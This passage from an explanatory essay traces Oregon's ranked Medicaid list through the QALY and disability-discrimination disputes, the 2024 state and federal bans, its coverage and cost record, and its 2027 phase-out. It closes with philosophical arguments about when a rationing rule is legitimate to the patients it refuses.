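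A later change in wording may have hurt people whose conditions doctors can manage but not cure. In 2006, the score for healthy life measured how much harm the untreated condition would do. By 2013, it measured how much the treatment would help. Since the formula still multiplies this score by effectiveness, it now counts a treatment's limits twice. Suppose a condition would score 10 for harm and a treatment prevents half of that harm, for an effectiveness of 2.5 out of 5. Under the old definition, healthy life contributes 10 × 2.5 = 25 before weighting, half of what a complete cure would contribute. Under the new one, it contributes 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, a quarter of what a cure would.

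### The dispute over QALYs returns

In March 2022 the National Council on Disability complained to the federal Medicaid agency that Oregon was still using QALYs. It asked the agency to go back to the policy of 1992 and not to renew Oregon's waiver until the state promised to stop. Oregon had told the Council that it used QALYs to contain costs and that this did not discriminate. The Council was not persuaded, though it admitted that it didn't know whether Oregon's use of QALYs kept patients from the most effective medicines. It also said it did not object to cost-effectiveness analysis in general.

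The Health Evidence Review Commission responded by reviewing its own decisions in *HERC Use of Quality Adjusted Life Years*. Staff searched the records since 2017, along with some earlier decisions about disability, and found twelve topics on which the meeting papers mentioned QALYs. Ten ended in new, wider or reaffirmed coverage. For example, QALYs had counted significantly in favour of cataract surgery and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. A high cost per QALY was a reason for refusing to pay in only one of the other two cases, a type of breast scan.

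This is fairly good evidence that QALYs were doing little harm by 2022, but weaker evidence about earlier years. After the legislature told the Commission in 2005 to consider cost-effectiveness, the Commission adopted a grading scale for new treatments, which it kept until 2017. A treatment that worked better than the existing one got a B, for "strong evidence", if its extra cost was less than $25,000 per QALY or year of life gained, and a C if its extra cost was between $25,000 and $125,000.

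The Commission says in its defence that it used QALYs only to compare treatments for the same condition, but it applied the same dollar limits to every condition. Suppose a new treatment costs an extra $200,000 and adds ten years of life. For patients in full health, that is ten QALYs at $20,000 each, which earns a B. For patients with a disability that halves the value of each year, it is five QALYs at $40,000 each, which earns a C. Counting unadjusted years of life, which the scale also allowed, would have given both groups a B. So whether the scale disadvantaged disabled patients depended on which measure the analysts chose.

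The Health Evidence Review Commission's *Policy Statement on HERC Use of Quality Adjusted Life Years* (2022) sets out two options on which the Commission asked for comments in October 2022. Under the first, staff would use QALYs only to compare treatments for the same population and never to rank lines. Under the second, they would stop mentioning QALYs and black out every reference to them in published studies. Tony Coelho, who chairs an advocacy coalition called the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, opposed both in *Chairman Coelho Testifies in Oregon Against Use of QALYs*. He argued that ordinary clinical research can already compare treatments for the same patients, and that blacking out the word was useless because QALYs influence every part of a study that uses them. The second argument is right about a study's estimates of value for money, but the clinical results that go into those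 estimates, such as the number of deaths in a drug trial, are just as sound after an economist has used them to calculate QALYs.

### The 2024 state law

A bill to ban such measures failed in 2023 after the state health agency objected that it was too broad, according to The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory*. In 2024 the agency supported a narrower bill, which both chambers passed that February. It took effect on 1 January 2025.

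The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) bars the Commission from relying on any "quality of life in general measure" to decide whether a service is cost-effective, what it is worth or whether to recommend it. The law defines this as an assessment that values a year in perfect health more than a year in less than perfect health. The Commission may still consider a study that contains such a measure, but only if a staff member who is trained in detecting bias and has no part in evaluating the treatment finds that the measure did not influence the conclusions. Staff must then black out the references to the measure. This process is close to the option that Coelho had rejected, but it adds a reviewer.

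Read literally, the definition would rule out much more than QALYs. If an assessment can't value a healthy year above an unhealthy one, it can't count ten years of easier walking as a benefit of a hip replacement. The law avoids this with an exception for clinical trials that ask patients to rate their own pain, function or general health, so the Commission can use hip patients' ratings from such trials. But those ratings don't show whether relieving their pain matters more than treating someone else's depression, and the Commission has to compare the two to rank them. The law also still requires the Commission to consider cost-effectiveness, but doesn't provide a substitute for the QALY.

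In *Changes to HERC statute*, the Commission's director, Gingerich (2024), acknowledged that QALYs can discriminate and that the list had "used a similar concept to rank lines". This went further than the 2022 review. Disability Rights Oregon, the legal advocacy group behind much of the campaign, incorrectly claims in *Oregon Passes Senate Bill 1508-A to Ban Quality-Adjusted Life-Years in Oregon* that a QALY formula had determined coverage for 30 years. The Commission abandoned its QALY formula in 1990, and the list that took effect in 1994 started from deaths prevented and cost. QALYs did play a limited part in later decisions.

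In *SB 1508 Information and Planned Implementation* (2024), the Oregon Health Authority promised to search the Commission's papers back to 2007 and reconsider every decision to limit coverage in which QALYs appeared. It also promised an advisory panel for people with disabilities and chronic diseases, and Gingerich planned for disabled people to hold most of the seats. The panel would let people with disabilities say which outcomes research should measure, whereas in 1990 the state had asked a random sample of Oregonians to imagine life with a disability.

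### The federal rule

Three months after the Oregon vote, the federal government settled part of the question for the whole country. HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), which took effect on 8 July 2024, updated the regulations under section 504, the older law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The resulting section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods* (2024), bars programmes that receive HHS money from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people an equal chance of a service. Other uses of such measures remain legal, according to Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act*.

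The federal rule is narrower than Oregon's law and addresses the flaw in the old scale more precisely. That scale counted saving the life of someone who would need a walker as 0.627 of a life, and a programme that used this figure to refuse treatment would now break the rule. The rule still allows a programme to value a treatment because it lets someone walk again. A method that counted every added year of life equally and gave separate credit for better function would fit the rule's wording. Oregon's definition might forbid even that method, because the credit for function makes a healthier year worth more.

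Both bans were still in place in 2026. HHS amended the section 504 regulations that May, but GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, found that the change only gave organisations more time to make their websites and apps accessible. Disability Rights Oregon (2025) treated the state ban as current law in its December 2025 testimony. The state ban covers the list, the state health agency's own coverage decisions and the agency's controls on access to services. As worded, it will therefore continue to apply after the state stops using the list to decide coverage in January 2027.

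## What did the list achieve, and why does it stop deciding coverage in 2027?

The Oregon Health Plan quickly covered more people, which was Kitzhaber's main goal. Bodenheimer reports that in its first three years it added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, an increase of 39 percent. Most of the money for this came from new revenue, chiefly a cigarette tax, and from moving patients into managed care, while the list contributed little.

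### Coverage and cost after 1994

Estimates of how far Oregon's uninsured rate fell vary widely. Census figures show a drop from 14 to 12 percent between 1991 and 1995, while the national rate rose from 14 to 15 percent. State figures show a drop from 18 to 11 percent. Ham (1998), in *Retracing the Oregon trail*, dates that drop to 1993–96 and credits economic growth as well as the plan. He must be right that the plan was only part of the cause, because its 100,000 new members were about 3 percent of Oregon's 3.2 million people. Even if all of them had been uninsured before, they would explain less than half of a seven-point fall.

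Oregon's Medicaid spending rose by 36 percent between 1993 and 1996, slightly less than membership, so spending per member fell by about 2 percent. Nationally, spending rose by 30 percent and membership by 11 percent, so spending per member rose by about 17 percent. The list probably explains only a small part of the difference between Oregon and the country. State administrators estimated that over five years it saved about 2 percent of what the old programme would have spent.

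### Why the savings were small

The state calculated that services below the funding line accounted for about 10 percent of medical spending, and it reduced its payments to health plans accordingly. This figure and the administrators' 2 percent probably differ because they have different baselines. The 10 percent compares the funded services with the entire list, while the 2 percent compares the new programme with the old one. That second comparison reflects additions as well as cuts, because the old programme had not paid for dental care or most transplants.

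The funding line also moved very little, judging roughly by the share of lines funded. Line numbers are not always comparable across years because the Commission merges, splits and reorders lines.

| Year | Lines on the list | Last funded line | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 745 | 581 | 78% |
| 1998 | 743 | 574 | 77% |
| 2002 | 736 | 566 | 77% |
| 2012 | 692 | 498 | 72% |
| 2026 | 641 | 470 | 73% |

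The largest single cut came in 1996, when the legislature moved the line from 606 to 581. Even the full seven-line cut it wanted in 1997 would have saved only about 0.4 percent of spending, if those lines cost about as much as the average line below them. Health Economics Research's federally funded *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration* found that the need for state and federal approval made cuts cumbersome. Federal officials did not approve the next list, with the line at 574, until May 1998.

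A bigger obstacle was that the most expensive care tends to save lives, so the Commission ranked it high. Kidney transplants for kidney failure and liver transplants for children born with blocked bile ducts were both far above the line. A legislature could remove dozens of cheap treatments for minor conditions without saving much.

Medicaid always paid for diagnosis, so someone with acute bronchitis, which was below the line, could see a doctor and get treatment at the same visit. Doctors occasionally recorded a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness was below it.

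Health plans could use their fixed budgets to pay for care the list left unfunded. CareOregon, for example, approved $75,000 of treatment, chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the list's funding line. The state paid the plan nothing extra in such cases, so it saved money even though the patient still received the unfunded treatment.

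### Patients who needed care below the line

Bodenheimer thought most treatments below the line did little good, but the patients who went without them were less sure. In 1996 Health Economics Research surveyed the plan's members, leaving disabled and elderly people for a later report. About 32 percent said they had been told that the plan would not pay for care they thought they needed. Many had broken a managed-care rule, for instance by going to an emergency room without approval, but the most common reason was that the service was below the line, which had happened to about 12 percent of members.

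Half of the people with an uncovered service got it anyway. Some paid for it themselves, and in 8 percent of cases the plan eventually paid, presumably after an appeal. Among those who went without, 60 percent said their health got worse as a result. That share was higher for services below the line, such as nicotine patches, hernia repair and treatment for back pain. If half of the 12 percent also went without, at least 3 or 4 percent of members believed that a refusal based on the list had harmed them.

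These are patients' own reports, and a bad back may get worse even with treatment. But the Commission later agreed with the patients on two of the three examples. Help with quitting tobacco is now on line 5, and back pain is also on a funded line.

### Did openness make benefits more generous?

Kitzhaber recalls in Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026) that Oregon's 1987 decision to stop paying for transplants was at first "pretty much unreported and uncontroversial". After 1994, anyone could see which diagnoses a cut would affect. Political scientists who reviewed the plan's first six years called it a paradox that the more openly a government rations care, the harder it becomes to refuse any. They thought public debate had made Oregon's benefits more generous, and that a government trying to save money would do better to cap budgets and leave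 most refusals to doctors.

The new benefits fit this argument. Oregon restored the transplants that its planners had once used as the standard example of care to cut, and added dental care. But the effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of the federal veto. Legislators did vote publicly for cuts in 1996 and 1997, and federal officials reduced the second cut. The best evidence for the paradox is that legislators asked for such small cuts.

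Even if the argument is right, quiet rationing isn't necessarily better. A patient who doesn't know that a budget influenced a doctor's advice has nothing to appeal against. The political scientists had shown that open ranking was a poor way to save money, but not that it was an unfair way to set limits.

### The collapse of 2003

In 2001 the legislature tried the original bargain again, offering some members less so that the plan could cover more people. It divided the programme in two. Children, pregnant women, elderly and disabled people, and families on welfare would keep the existing benefits, now called OHP Plus. Other adults, including those who had gained coverage in 1994, would get a cheaper package called OHP Standard. The state hoped to use the savings and additional federal money to cover people with incomes up to 185 percent of the poverty level.

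The new package could cost no more than 78 percent of the old one. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritized List of Benefit Packages for OHP Standard* (2002) reports that the Commission first considered raising the funding line but "quickly dismissed" the option. To save 22 percent, the legislature would have had to move the line from 566 to 350 or higher on the list, removing at least 216 lines from coverage. Medicaid would have stopped treating some treatable cancers and most diseases that don't threaten life, including glaucoma and simple fractures. The commissioners had spent more than a decade ranking services so that legislators could cut from the bottom, but a cut this large would have removed care that nobody was willing to refuse.

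The Commission turned to the methods of private insurance and ranked broad types of benefit, such as prescription drugs and dental care, each with a share of the cost that patients would pay. Hospital and physician services came first because federal law required them. A separate committee then chose the charges and a cutoff that left a package worth 86.1 percent of the old one. The planners subtracted 6 points because they expected the charges to make people use less care, and 2.1 points for higher premiums, bringing the figure to 78 percent. The committee recommended charging $250 for a hospital admission, $5 for a doctor's visit, and a premium of $6 a month for a single person with little or no income.

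The newly eligible adults had paid premiums since the 1990s, but those who fell behind could keep their coverage until their six-month enrolment period ended. The 2003 redesign raised premiums and other charges and set rigid payment deadlines, according to research by Bill Wright and colleagues reproduced in PNHP's *Disastrous results of higher premiums and cost sharing for Oregon Health Plan*.

The political scientist Jonathan Oberlander describes the results in Relias Media's *Oregon experience can influence state reform efforts*. Enrolment among these adults fell from 104,000 in January 2003 to 49,000 that December, and to about 24,000 over the next year and a half. Oregon closed OHP Standard to new members in 2004. The state's uninsured rate rose back to 17 percent, almost exactly its level before 1994.

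The poorest members suffered most. The number with no income fell from 42,000 to 17,500. In a survey of nearly 3,000 members in December 2003, 45 percent of those who had been on OHP Standard in February had lost their coverage, and 72 percent of those who lost it were still uninsured. Their most common reason was that they could not afford the premiums.

Oberlander's *Health Reform Interrupted* (2007) examined what had gone wrong. PsychiatryOnline's *Groundbreaking Health Care Reform Victim of Politics, Bad Decisions* (2007) summarises his explanation as a mixture of political miscalculation in Oregon, federal interference, bad economic luck and lost momentum. *Defining basic health benefits* (2008), an essay in *Family Medicine*, blames the recession and the plan's failure to control health costs. The two accounts are compatible. A recession would have strained any version of the plan,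 but the state chose to enforce premiums strictly on people with almost no money.

The episode also weakens the claim that openness protects benefits. The cuts went through even though the Commission published its ranked packages and the committee held ten sessions and heard public testimony before it settled on the charges. Copayments of a few dollars did far more damage to coverage than any movement of the funding line, but they were probably much easier to defend in public than a refusal to treat broken bones.

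### A frozen line

Oregon had another budget crisis in 2011, when Kitzhaber was governor again. He told Willamette Week that the traditional options were to drop tens of thousands of people from coverage or cut provider payments by about 40 percent. Instead, he reorganised care through regional bodies called coordinated care organisations (CCOs), which manage the plan's benefits for most members. He credits them with net savings of more than $1 billion in five years.

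In 2012 federal officials stopped letting the legislature move the funding line if the change would reduce benefits. Under the terms quoted in *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* (Sandoe, 2025), the line had to stay in the same place relative to the conditions around it, between chronic sinusitis and keratoconjunctivitis, an eye inflammation. It was still there in 2026, when keratoconjunctivitis was on line 471, the first unfunded line.

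For its last fourteen years, the list could not serve its designers' purpose because legislators could use it to fund more lines but had to find savings elsewhere. The Commission kept reviewing evidence and adjusting the list, and the rankings still determined which treatments Medicaid refused.

### Children leave the list first

Federal law entitles people under 21 on Medicaid to screening and all medically necessary treatment, a benefit known as EPSDT (Early and Periodic Screening, Diagnostic and Treatment). A treatment is medically necessary, roughly, if the patient needs it and there is evidence that it works. Oregon's waiver had exempted the state from part of this duty, so Medicaid could deny a child a treatment because it ranked below the list's funding line.

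The state planned to ask for the exemption again in 2022, but backed down in February after advocates and children's organisations objected during the public comment period (Oregon Health Authority, *OHA announces intent to modify waiver request*, 2022). From 1 January 2023, the state could still use the list to approve a child's treatment but could no longer use it to rule treatment out. Treatments the list covered were considered medically necessary by default, and for any other treatment, someone had to review the individual child's case.

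This probably worked better for children with unusual needs, but it put more of the burden on their families. The Oregon Health Authority admitted that individual reviews could be "lengthy and burdensome". Children still routinely get treatments that are on a funded line, but getting any other treatment may take a persistent parent and a helpful doctor.

The change affected a large part of the programme. *The Oregon Health Plan in 2026 and Beyond* (Mautner and Smits, 2026) reports that Medicaid programmes cover 57 percent of Oregon's children. In 2025 the state extended the same entitlement to some young adults with special health care needs until they turn 26.

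### The 2022 terms

The waiver that federal officials approved in September 2022 set a deadline for adults too. Under its terms, which the Oregon Health Authority (2026) quoted to legislators, Oregon "must comply with all state plan rules" by 1 January 2027. A state plan is a state's standing agreement with the federal government about what its Medicaid programme covers. State plan rules forbid a state to deny a required service arbitrarily because of the patient's diagnosis, and drawing a funding line across a list of diagnoses comes very close to doing that.

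The state first presented the list's move from a waiver to the state plan as a success. Waivers exist to test new ideas, and Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022) explained that after 28 years the list "no longer needs to be tested" and would continue to guide benefits under the state plan. The Coalition for a Healthy Oregon, which represents CCOs, complains in *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) that the state later changed its position and announced that it would phase the list out.

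The state had no power to keep the ranking, though the coalition has a point about the messages. In December 2025 Emma Sandoe, Oregon's Medicaid director, asked federal officials whether the state could move the list into its state plan. They answered in January that it could not, and that it would have to describe each type of benefit and its limits in the ordinary way. The state could still use the list's clinical criteria to judge medical necessity, and federal officials would leave those criteria to the state, as long as patients could appeal.

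The waiver's terms concern the amount, duration and scope of services, and a list made without any QALYs would have lost its exemption too. That makes it hard to credit the change to the National Council on Disability, which had complained about QALYs six months before the waiver's approval.

### The bill that failed

State law still required a ranked list, so the Oregon Health Authority supported House Bill 4003 to change that requirement. The original bill would have replaced the list with "clinical coverage policies", according to *HB 4003 -3 Staff Measure Summary* (Kihn-Stang, 2026). The agency then backed an amendment that kept the list's name and removed only the ranking and the funding line. In *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*, Hathi and Sandoe (2026) told legislators that without a change in the law, patients might not know what Medicaid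 covered, and that Oregon could lose federal money if it kept using the list as before.

Kitzhaber drove to the capitol to oppose the bill, arguing that Oregon could settle its differences with federal officials without changing the law, and that legislators should not make such a decision in a 35-day session with one public hearing. CCOs opposed it too. Yamhill Community Care's *Opposition to HB 4003* (2026) called the list a "well-understood system" that gave members and providers clarity. Coalition for Healthy Oregon's *Questions and Comments on HB 4003* (2026) predicted that some of the most vulnerable people, including children, would lose access to the plan. The warning about children is hard to believe, because the funding line had not limited their care since 2023.

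The bill died in committee on 12 February 2026. Its sponsor, Rob Nosse, said legislators might consider changes to the law in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026). The opponents kept the ranked list in state law, but they could not restore its power over coverage. The agency had already told the committee it would make the federal changes by itself.

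They may also have lost a provision they wanted, since the amended bill would have required the agency to consult the Commission before any significant cut in benefits. In its letter to the committee, the agency promised to follow the spirit of the amendment if the bill failed, but it did not list this consultation among its specific commitments.

In late 2025 the state asked an advisory group of thirteen people from health care, tribal and advocacy organisations to help plan the change. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records that six voted to continue the list in the state plan if possible, two voted against and three abstained. Five of the six supporters came from CCOs and the sixth from a dental care organisation. The two opponents represented Disability Rights Oregon and a legal aid group, and the member from the Commission abstained.

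The organisations that manage care therefore valued the list more than those that represent patients in disputes over it. This doesn't prove the list was bad for patients, since a clear rule also helps them find out what they can get. But the legal aid group wanted the state to improve individual medical review even if the list survived, which suggests it objected to refusing people by category.

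### What remains, and what Medicaid will newly cover

Much of the list will remain in use without the ranking. Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026), the Commission will still pair diagnoses with treatments and write the clinical criteria, but it will reword its notes. For example, a note that now includes weight-loss surgery on line 317 for certain patients will instead state that the surgery is medically necessary for them.

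Many of the services on the 171 unfunded lines were treatments that other states would also refuse to cover because the evidence for them is weak, and Oregon can keep refusing them. The rest were medically necessary, but the state had decided not to pay for them. The Commission reviewed the unfunded lines in 2025 to separate the two groups.

In 2026, for example, Medicaid normally doesn't cover allergy shots for an adult with hay fever unless the patient also has asthma that the shots would help. From 2027, an adult can qualify with the allergy alone. The state also expects to cover physical therapy for chronic pelvic pain, treatment for fibromyalgia and tension headaches, and more eye conditions. Another addition, surgery for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, is important because these ulcers can lead to amputation.

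Medicaid will no longer refuse a drug just because the patient's condition was below the line. As Mautner and Smits point out, it can still prefer certain drugs, require advance approval or make patients try a cheaper drug first. Some people who could not get a drug under the old rules may therefore still have trouble getting it.

The state estimates that the extra services will raise its payments to CCOs by 0.7 percent. For patients outside CCOs, Oregon Health Authority's *OHA will add clinical coverage criteria to the Medicaid State Plan* (2026) puts the cost at about $6.9 million a year. The 0.7 percent is a forecast, but it is probably the best measure of how much Oregon was still saving by using the funding line to refuse necessary care. It is much lower than the 10 percent figure from the 1990s, partly because that figure also included children's care and treatments that Oregon will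 continue to refuse as unnecessary.

Oregon planned to submit its state plan amendments by 1 October 2026. Federal officials have 90 days to review them, so a decision could come as late as 30 December. No approval appears to have been announced by early December, but the list's exemption ends on 1 January 2027 whether or not the amendments are approved. The draft amendments cover the four types of transplant that Oregon stopped paying for in 1987 (bone marrow, heart, liver and pancreas), subject to clinical criteria.

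The funding line may return in another form. Most of the advisory group wanted the Commission to create a new category of services that are "not medically necessary or appropriate". It would resemble the old unfunded region, but without the exception for patients whose untreated condition makes another one worse. The disability and legal aid representatives voted against the idea, and the agency has promised to study it.

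### Cutting the budget without a ranking

Oregon is losing its ranking just as it needs to save a lot of money. The Oregon Health Authority's *New Federal Rules and Upcoming Changes to the Oregon Health Plan* (2026) projects that the 2025 federal budget law will cost the state about $12 billion in Medicaid funds over ten years. In July, the state was considering $421 million in cuts, including limits on treatments (KLCC, *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts, including fewer benefits*, 2026). In November, Dawson's *Facing cuts, Oregon could limit special Medicaid programs* (2026) reported plans to cut back benefits that the Biden administration had approved. Programmes for children and young adults with disabilities were at risk.

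Kitzhaber thinks this is the worst possible time to give up the list. "We ration health care all the time by income in this country," he told Willamette Week. He wants the state to set its limits openly and base them on evidence. He fears that without the list, agency officials will shape benefits with less public scrutiny. The agency answers that the Commission will keep its public meetings and that coverage will still depend on evidence.

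Much of the process will survive, as the agency says, but Kitzhaber is right that something important will be lost. A medical necessity test determines whether a patient needs a treatment. It doesn't help a legislature decide whether adults should lose dental care or glasses, both of which federal law lets a state drop. The ranking was supposed to provide such comparisons in advance, across all kinds of illness.

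Still, the state had not been able to use the ranking to cut benefits since 2012, and even Kitzhaber now looks elsewhere for savings. In the same interview, he suggested discussing a smaller package for Healthier Oregon, a mostly state-funded programme whose members include many undocumented immigrants. Members might keep good primary care and some protection against catastrophic costs until the crisis passed. This would keep people covered, as he has always wanted, but, like OHP Standard, it would give one group less than everyone else.

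The new federal law also limits eligibility. Starting on 1 January 2027, the day the list stops determining coverage, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or volunteer, or that they qualify for an exemption. Those who don't can lose their coverage altogether, the outcome Kitzhaber designed the plan to avoid.

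## What would make a priority rule legitimate to the people it refuses?

Suppose a woman on Oregon's Medicaid programme in 2026 has keratoconjunctivitis, the eye inflammation on line 471 of the list. Medicaid pays for the visit to diagnose it but normally not for the treatment, because funding stops at line 470. It would pay to treat chronic sinusitis, which is just above the cutoff. Her file was read correctly and the list was applied correctly, but she wants to know why she should accept the rule.

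A person refused under a priority rule might have reason to accept the decision even if she thinks it is wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, compares such decisions to a "not guilty" verdict, which people can accept after a fair trial even if they disagree with it. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason comes from the process, from who made the rule, or from how the rule treats her.

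### A fair process

The best-known answer is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed in 1997. Daniels thinks health care matters because health protects people's opportunities to carry out their plans for life. But he accepts that this principle is too general to rank treatments. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, lists three conflicts that Daniels thinks it leaves open:

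- how much priority the sickest should get when treating other people would do more good overall
- when small benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few
- how to weigh giving everyone a fair chance of some benefit against spending the money where it does the most good

Reasonable people answer these questions differently, so Daniels and Sabin ask what kind of process could make a decision fair despite the disagreement. In *Just Caring*, a review of a book by Leonard Fleck, Daniels explains that a rationing decision reached through a fair process is fair only until someone produces a good argument against it. In gambling, by contrast, no later argument can show that the result of a balanced roulette wheel was unfair.

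The table scores Oregon on the four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Oregon's score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decisions and reasons | Met for decisions, partly met for reasons | Anyone can look up a line, and the 2006 method came with published scores. In the 1990s commissioners moved most lines by hand and cited their "best judgment" |
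| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting health needs within a budget | Mostly met for the reasons, poorly met for who discussed them | The formula uses suffering, effectiveness and similar factors, but few Medicaid patients came to the 1990 meetings |
| Revision and appeal | People can challenge decisions, and decision-makers revise them | Strong on revision, weaker on appeal | Help with quitting tobacco and treatment for back pain moved above the cutoff. A patient can claim an exception, but this does not change her condition's rank |
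| Enforcement | Public regulation secures the other three conditions | Partly met | State law required public hearings. Federal officials forced changes to the list, but because of disability law, not because reasons were missing |

The woman with the eye inflammation can therefore see which conditions rank above hers, read how the formula works, and ask the Commission to reconsider at its next review. She will learn less about why funding stops where it does. Since 2012 federal officials have not let the legislature cut coverage by moving the line, and the legislature has not paid to extend coverage to her condition. A limited budget is a relevant reason for stopping somewhere, but a fair-minded patient might also want to know what the state spent the money on instead.

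Daniels and Sabin also expect that people will accept decisions more readily if the process meets these conditions. This claim about sociological legitimacy needs evidence. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* does not yet provide it, because the paper only describes a plan to study the bodies that bought local health care in England.

### What counts as a relevant reason?

Critics have mostly attacked the relevance condition. Daniels and Sabin never define a "fair-minded" person, so it's hard to say which reasons such a person would reject. Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, suggest as a minimum standard that relevant reasons be impartial, logically sound, consistent with the evidence and based on stated assumptions. That would rule out prejudice and bad science, but it probably wouldn't rule out a ranking that put the woman's condition ten lines higher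 or lower.

Badano objects that nearly anything can count as relevant. His example is Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the National Health Service must pay for new drugs. Daniels regards NICE as a success for his approach. NICE starts from cost-effectiveness. If a drug does badly on that test, NICE may also consider how severe the disease is, whether the drug is innovative, whether the patients are children or near the end of life, and what stakeholders say. With so many factors and no rule for weighing them, officials have to rely on intuition, so they can't fully explain their decision to a patient who is refused a drug.

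Badano worries that powerful interests can hide behind such judgments. In 2005 newspapers and patient groups pressed the health service to pay for the cancer drug Herceptin for women with early breast cancer. European regulators did not yet have the information to judge whether it was safe for that use. One local health authority refused to bypass the licensing process, then reversed its decision after the health secretary met its staff. Badano accepts that publicity helps, because no official would give political pressure as a reason. But an official who yields to pressure can still say that the balance of values seemed right.

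Oregon's 1994 list was open to the same suspicion, since commissioners had adjusted about three-quarters of its lines by hand. The 2006 formula leaves much less room for suspicion because anyone who wanted to favour one condition would have to change a published score, argue for changing a category weight that also applied to many other conditions, or make one of the few remaining hand adjustments.

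### Rules that people impose on themselves

Leonard Fleck argues in *Just Health Care Rationing* that a rationing rule binds the people it refuses if they imposed it on themselves. He borrows an example from the physician David Eddy. A 50-year-old woman has breast cancer that has spread. A bone marrow transplant would cost $150,000 and give her at best a 5 percent chance of a cure. The same money would buy ten years of mammograms for 150 women and, by Eddy's figures, save seven of them.

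Fleck supposes that ten years earlier this woman and her colleagues, worried about their insurance premiums, had agreed to cover mammograms instead of transplants. If screening then fails to catch her cancer in time, she is in his view unfortunate but not unjustly treated, because she made the choice herself. He adds that an administrator who gave in to her pleas would be unjust to everyone else who had kept to the agreement, so he rejects any duty of rescue that would override the agreement.

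This works only if people choose the rule without knowing whether it will end up refusing them. Fleck thinks health care comes close to meeting this condition, because most people don't know what illnesses they will get. Their position is a real-life version of John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. For the same reason, Fleck's model assumes a single health plan for the whole country, with no Medicaid, Medicare or private insurers.

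Oregon did not meet that condition. An Oregonian with good insurance through her job didn't know whether she would ever have an eye inflammation, but she could be fairly sure that the list would not apply to her if she did. Nagel quotes a summary of the opponents' complaint that the cutoff was "a line drawn by us for them". So nobody can honestly tell the woman on line 471 that she and her fellow citizens all accepted the same limit.

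Fleck knew that Oregon fell short of his ideal and defended the plan as "just enough". He argued that critics could show the plan exploited the poor only by proving that it left poor people worse off as a group and that they would not freely choose it. He thought both claims were false. The state was adding at least $30 million to Medicaid, and 42 percent more poor people would qualify. Under the old rules, someone who took a part-time job could lose Medicaid without being able to afford private insurance. A poor person might sensibly give up coverage for an experimental transplant they were very unlikely to need in return for secure access to ordinary care.

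Some critics even denied that the poor would gain. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) argued that critically ill poor people would be worse off, because the new law excused hospitals from their duty to treat emergencies when the condition was not covered. This exemption would have affected few patients, since the Commission ranked most life-saving care well above the line, but it could have harmed them gravely.

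Fleck is probably right that many uninsured people would have taken the bargain. But he was predicting their consent, and Nagel noted that apparently nobody had asked for it. The bargain is also a weaker argument in 2026 than in 1994, because most states now cover poor adults without ranking services. The woman can fairly ask why her coverage should still depend on a ranked list.

### Who should decide for everyone else?

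Daniels objects that Fleck's approach is impractical if everyone a rule might affect must help make it, especially since new treatments would keep reopening old decisions. Fleck's 1992 proposal partly avoids this problem by using a council of about fifty citizens in each congressional district, or roughly 22,000 people nationwide. Each council would elect one member to a national health congress. Doctors, insurers and hospital administrators could advise the councils but not join them. The US Congress would set the budget but have no say over the priorities, much as Oregon separated the budget from the ranking. Fleck thought this separation would keep interest groups out.

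Battisti and Mannelli think an elected representative should choose the criteria for allocating care when citizens cannot agree on values. Doctors would advise on how well a treatment works, and ethicists on whether an argument is sound. Their argument is about choices between individual patients, such as who gets an intensive care bed, but it applies to a list as well.

Oregon followed neither model, since it left the ranking to an appointed Commission made up mostly of health professionals. Nagel reasonably suggests that a body that takes binding decisions away from a legislature should be better than the legislature at either deliberation or representation, and not much worse at the other. The Commission probably examined medical priorities more carefully than legislators would have, but it is much harder to argue that it represented the public nearly as well.

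### The same values, opposite orders

The community meetings identified general values, and people who hold the same values can rank the same treatments in opposite orders. Even if poor Oregonians had filled the meetings, the Commission would not have learned where to rank the woman's condition.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $100,000 would treat either 100 people with her eye inflammation or 1,000 people with sinusitis. For a year, treatment would improve each eye patient's well-being by 0.2 and each sinusitis patient's by 0.05. Two commissioners want to respect both quality of life, which came second at the meetings, and benefit to many, which came seventh.

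The first commissioner gives priority to the higher-ranked value, which is how much treatment improves each patient's life, and considers the number of patients only to break a tie. She puts the eye treatment first because 0.2 is more than 0.05. The second commissioner thinks both values should always count, so he multiplies them. The eye treatment scores 100 × 0.2 = 20 and the sinusitis treatment scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so he puts sinusitis first. If the state can afford only one of the two, whether the woman is treated depends on which commissioner prevails, and nothing people said at the meetings shows that either has misread them.

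Oregon's Commission could cite public support for prevention both in 1991, when it ranked treatment for acute fatal illness first, and in 2006, when it ranked chronic disease management above such treatment.

To close this gap, people would have to say how much of one value they would give up for another, not just discuss general values further. The health economist Erik Nord thought researchers could measure this with person trade-offs, which ask people directly about rationing choices. Daniels objected that the lack of agreed principles called for a fair procedure instead. Peter Ubel and his colleagues later found the answers inconsistent. Even from a consistent answer, the woman would learn what other people prefer, but that alone would not give her a reason to accept it.

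### Limits on what any process can justify

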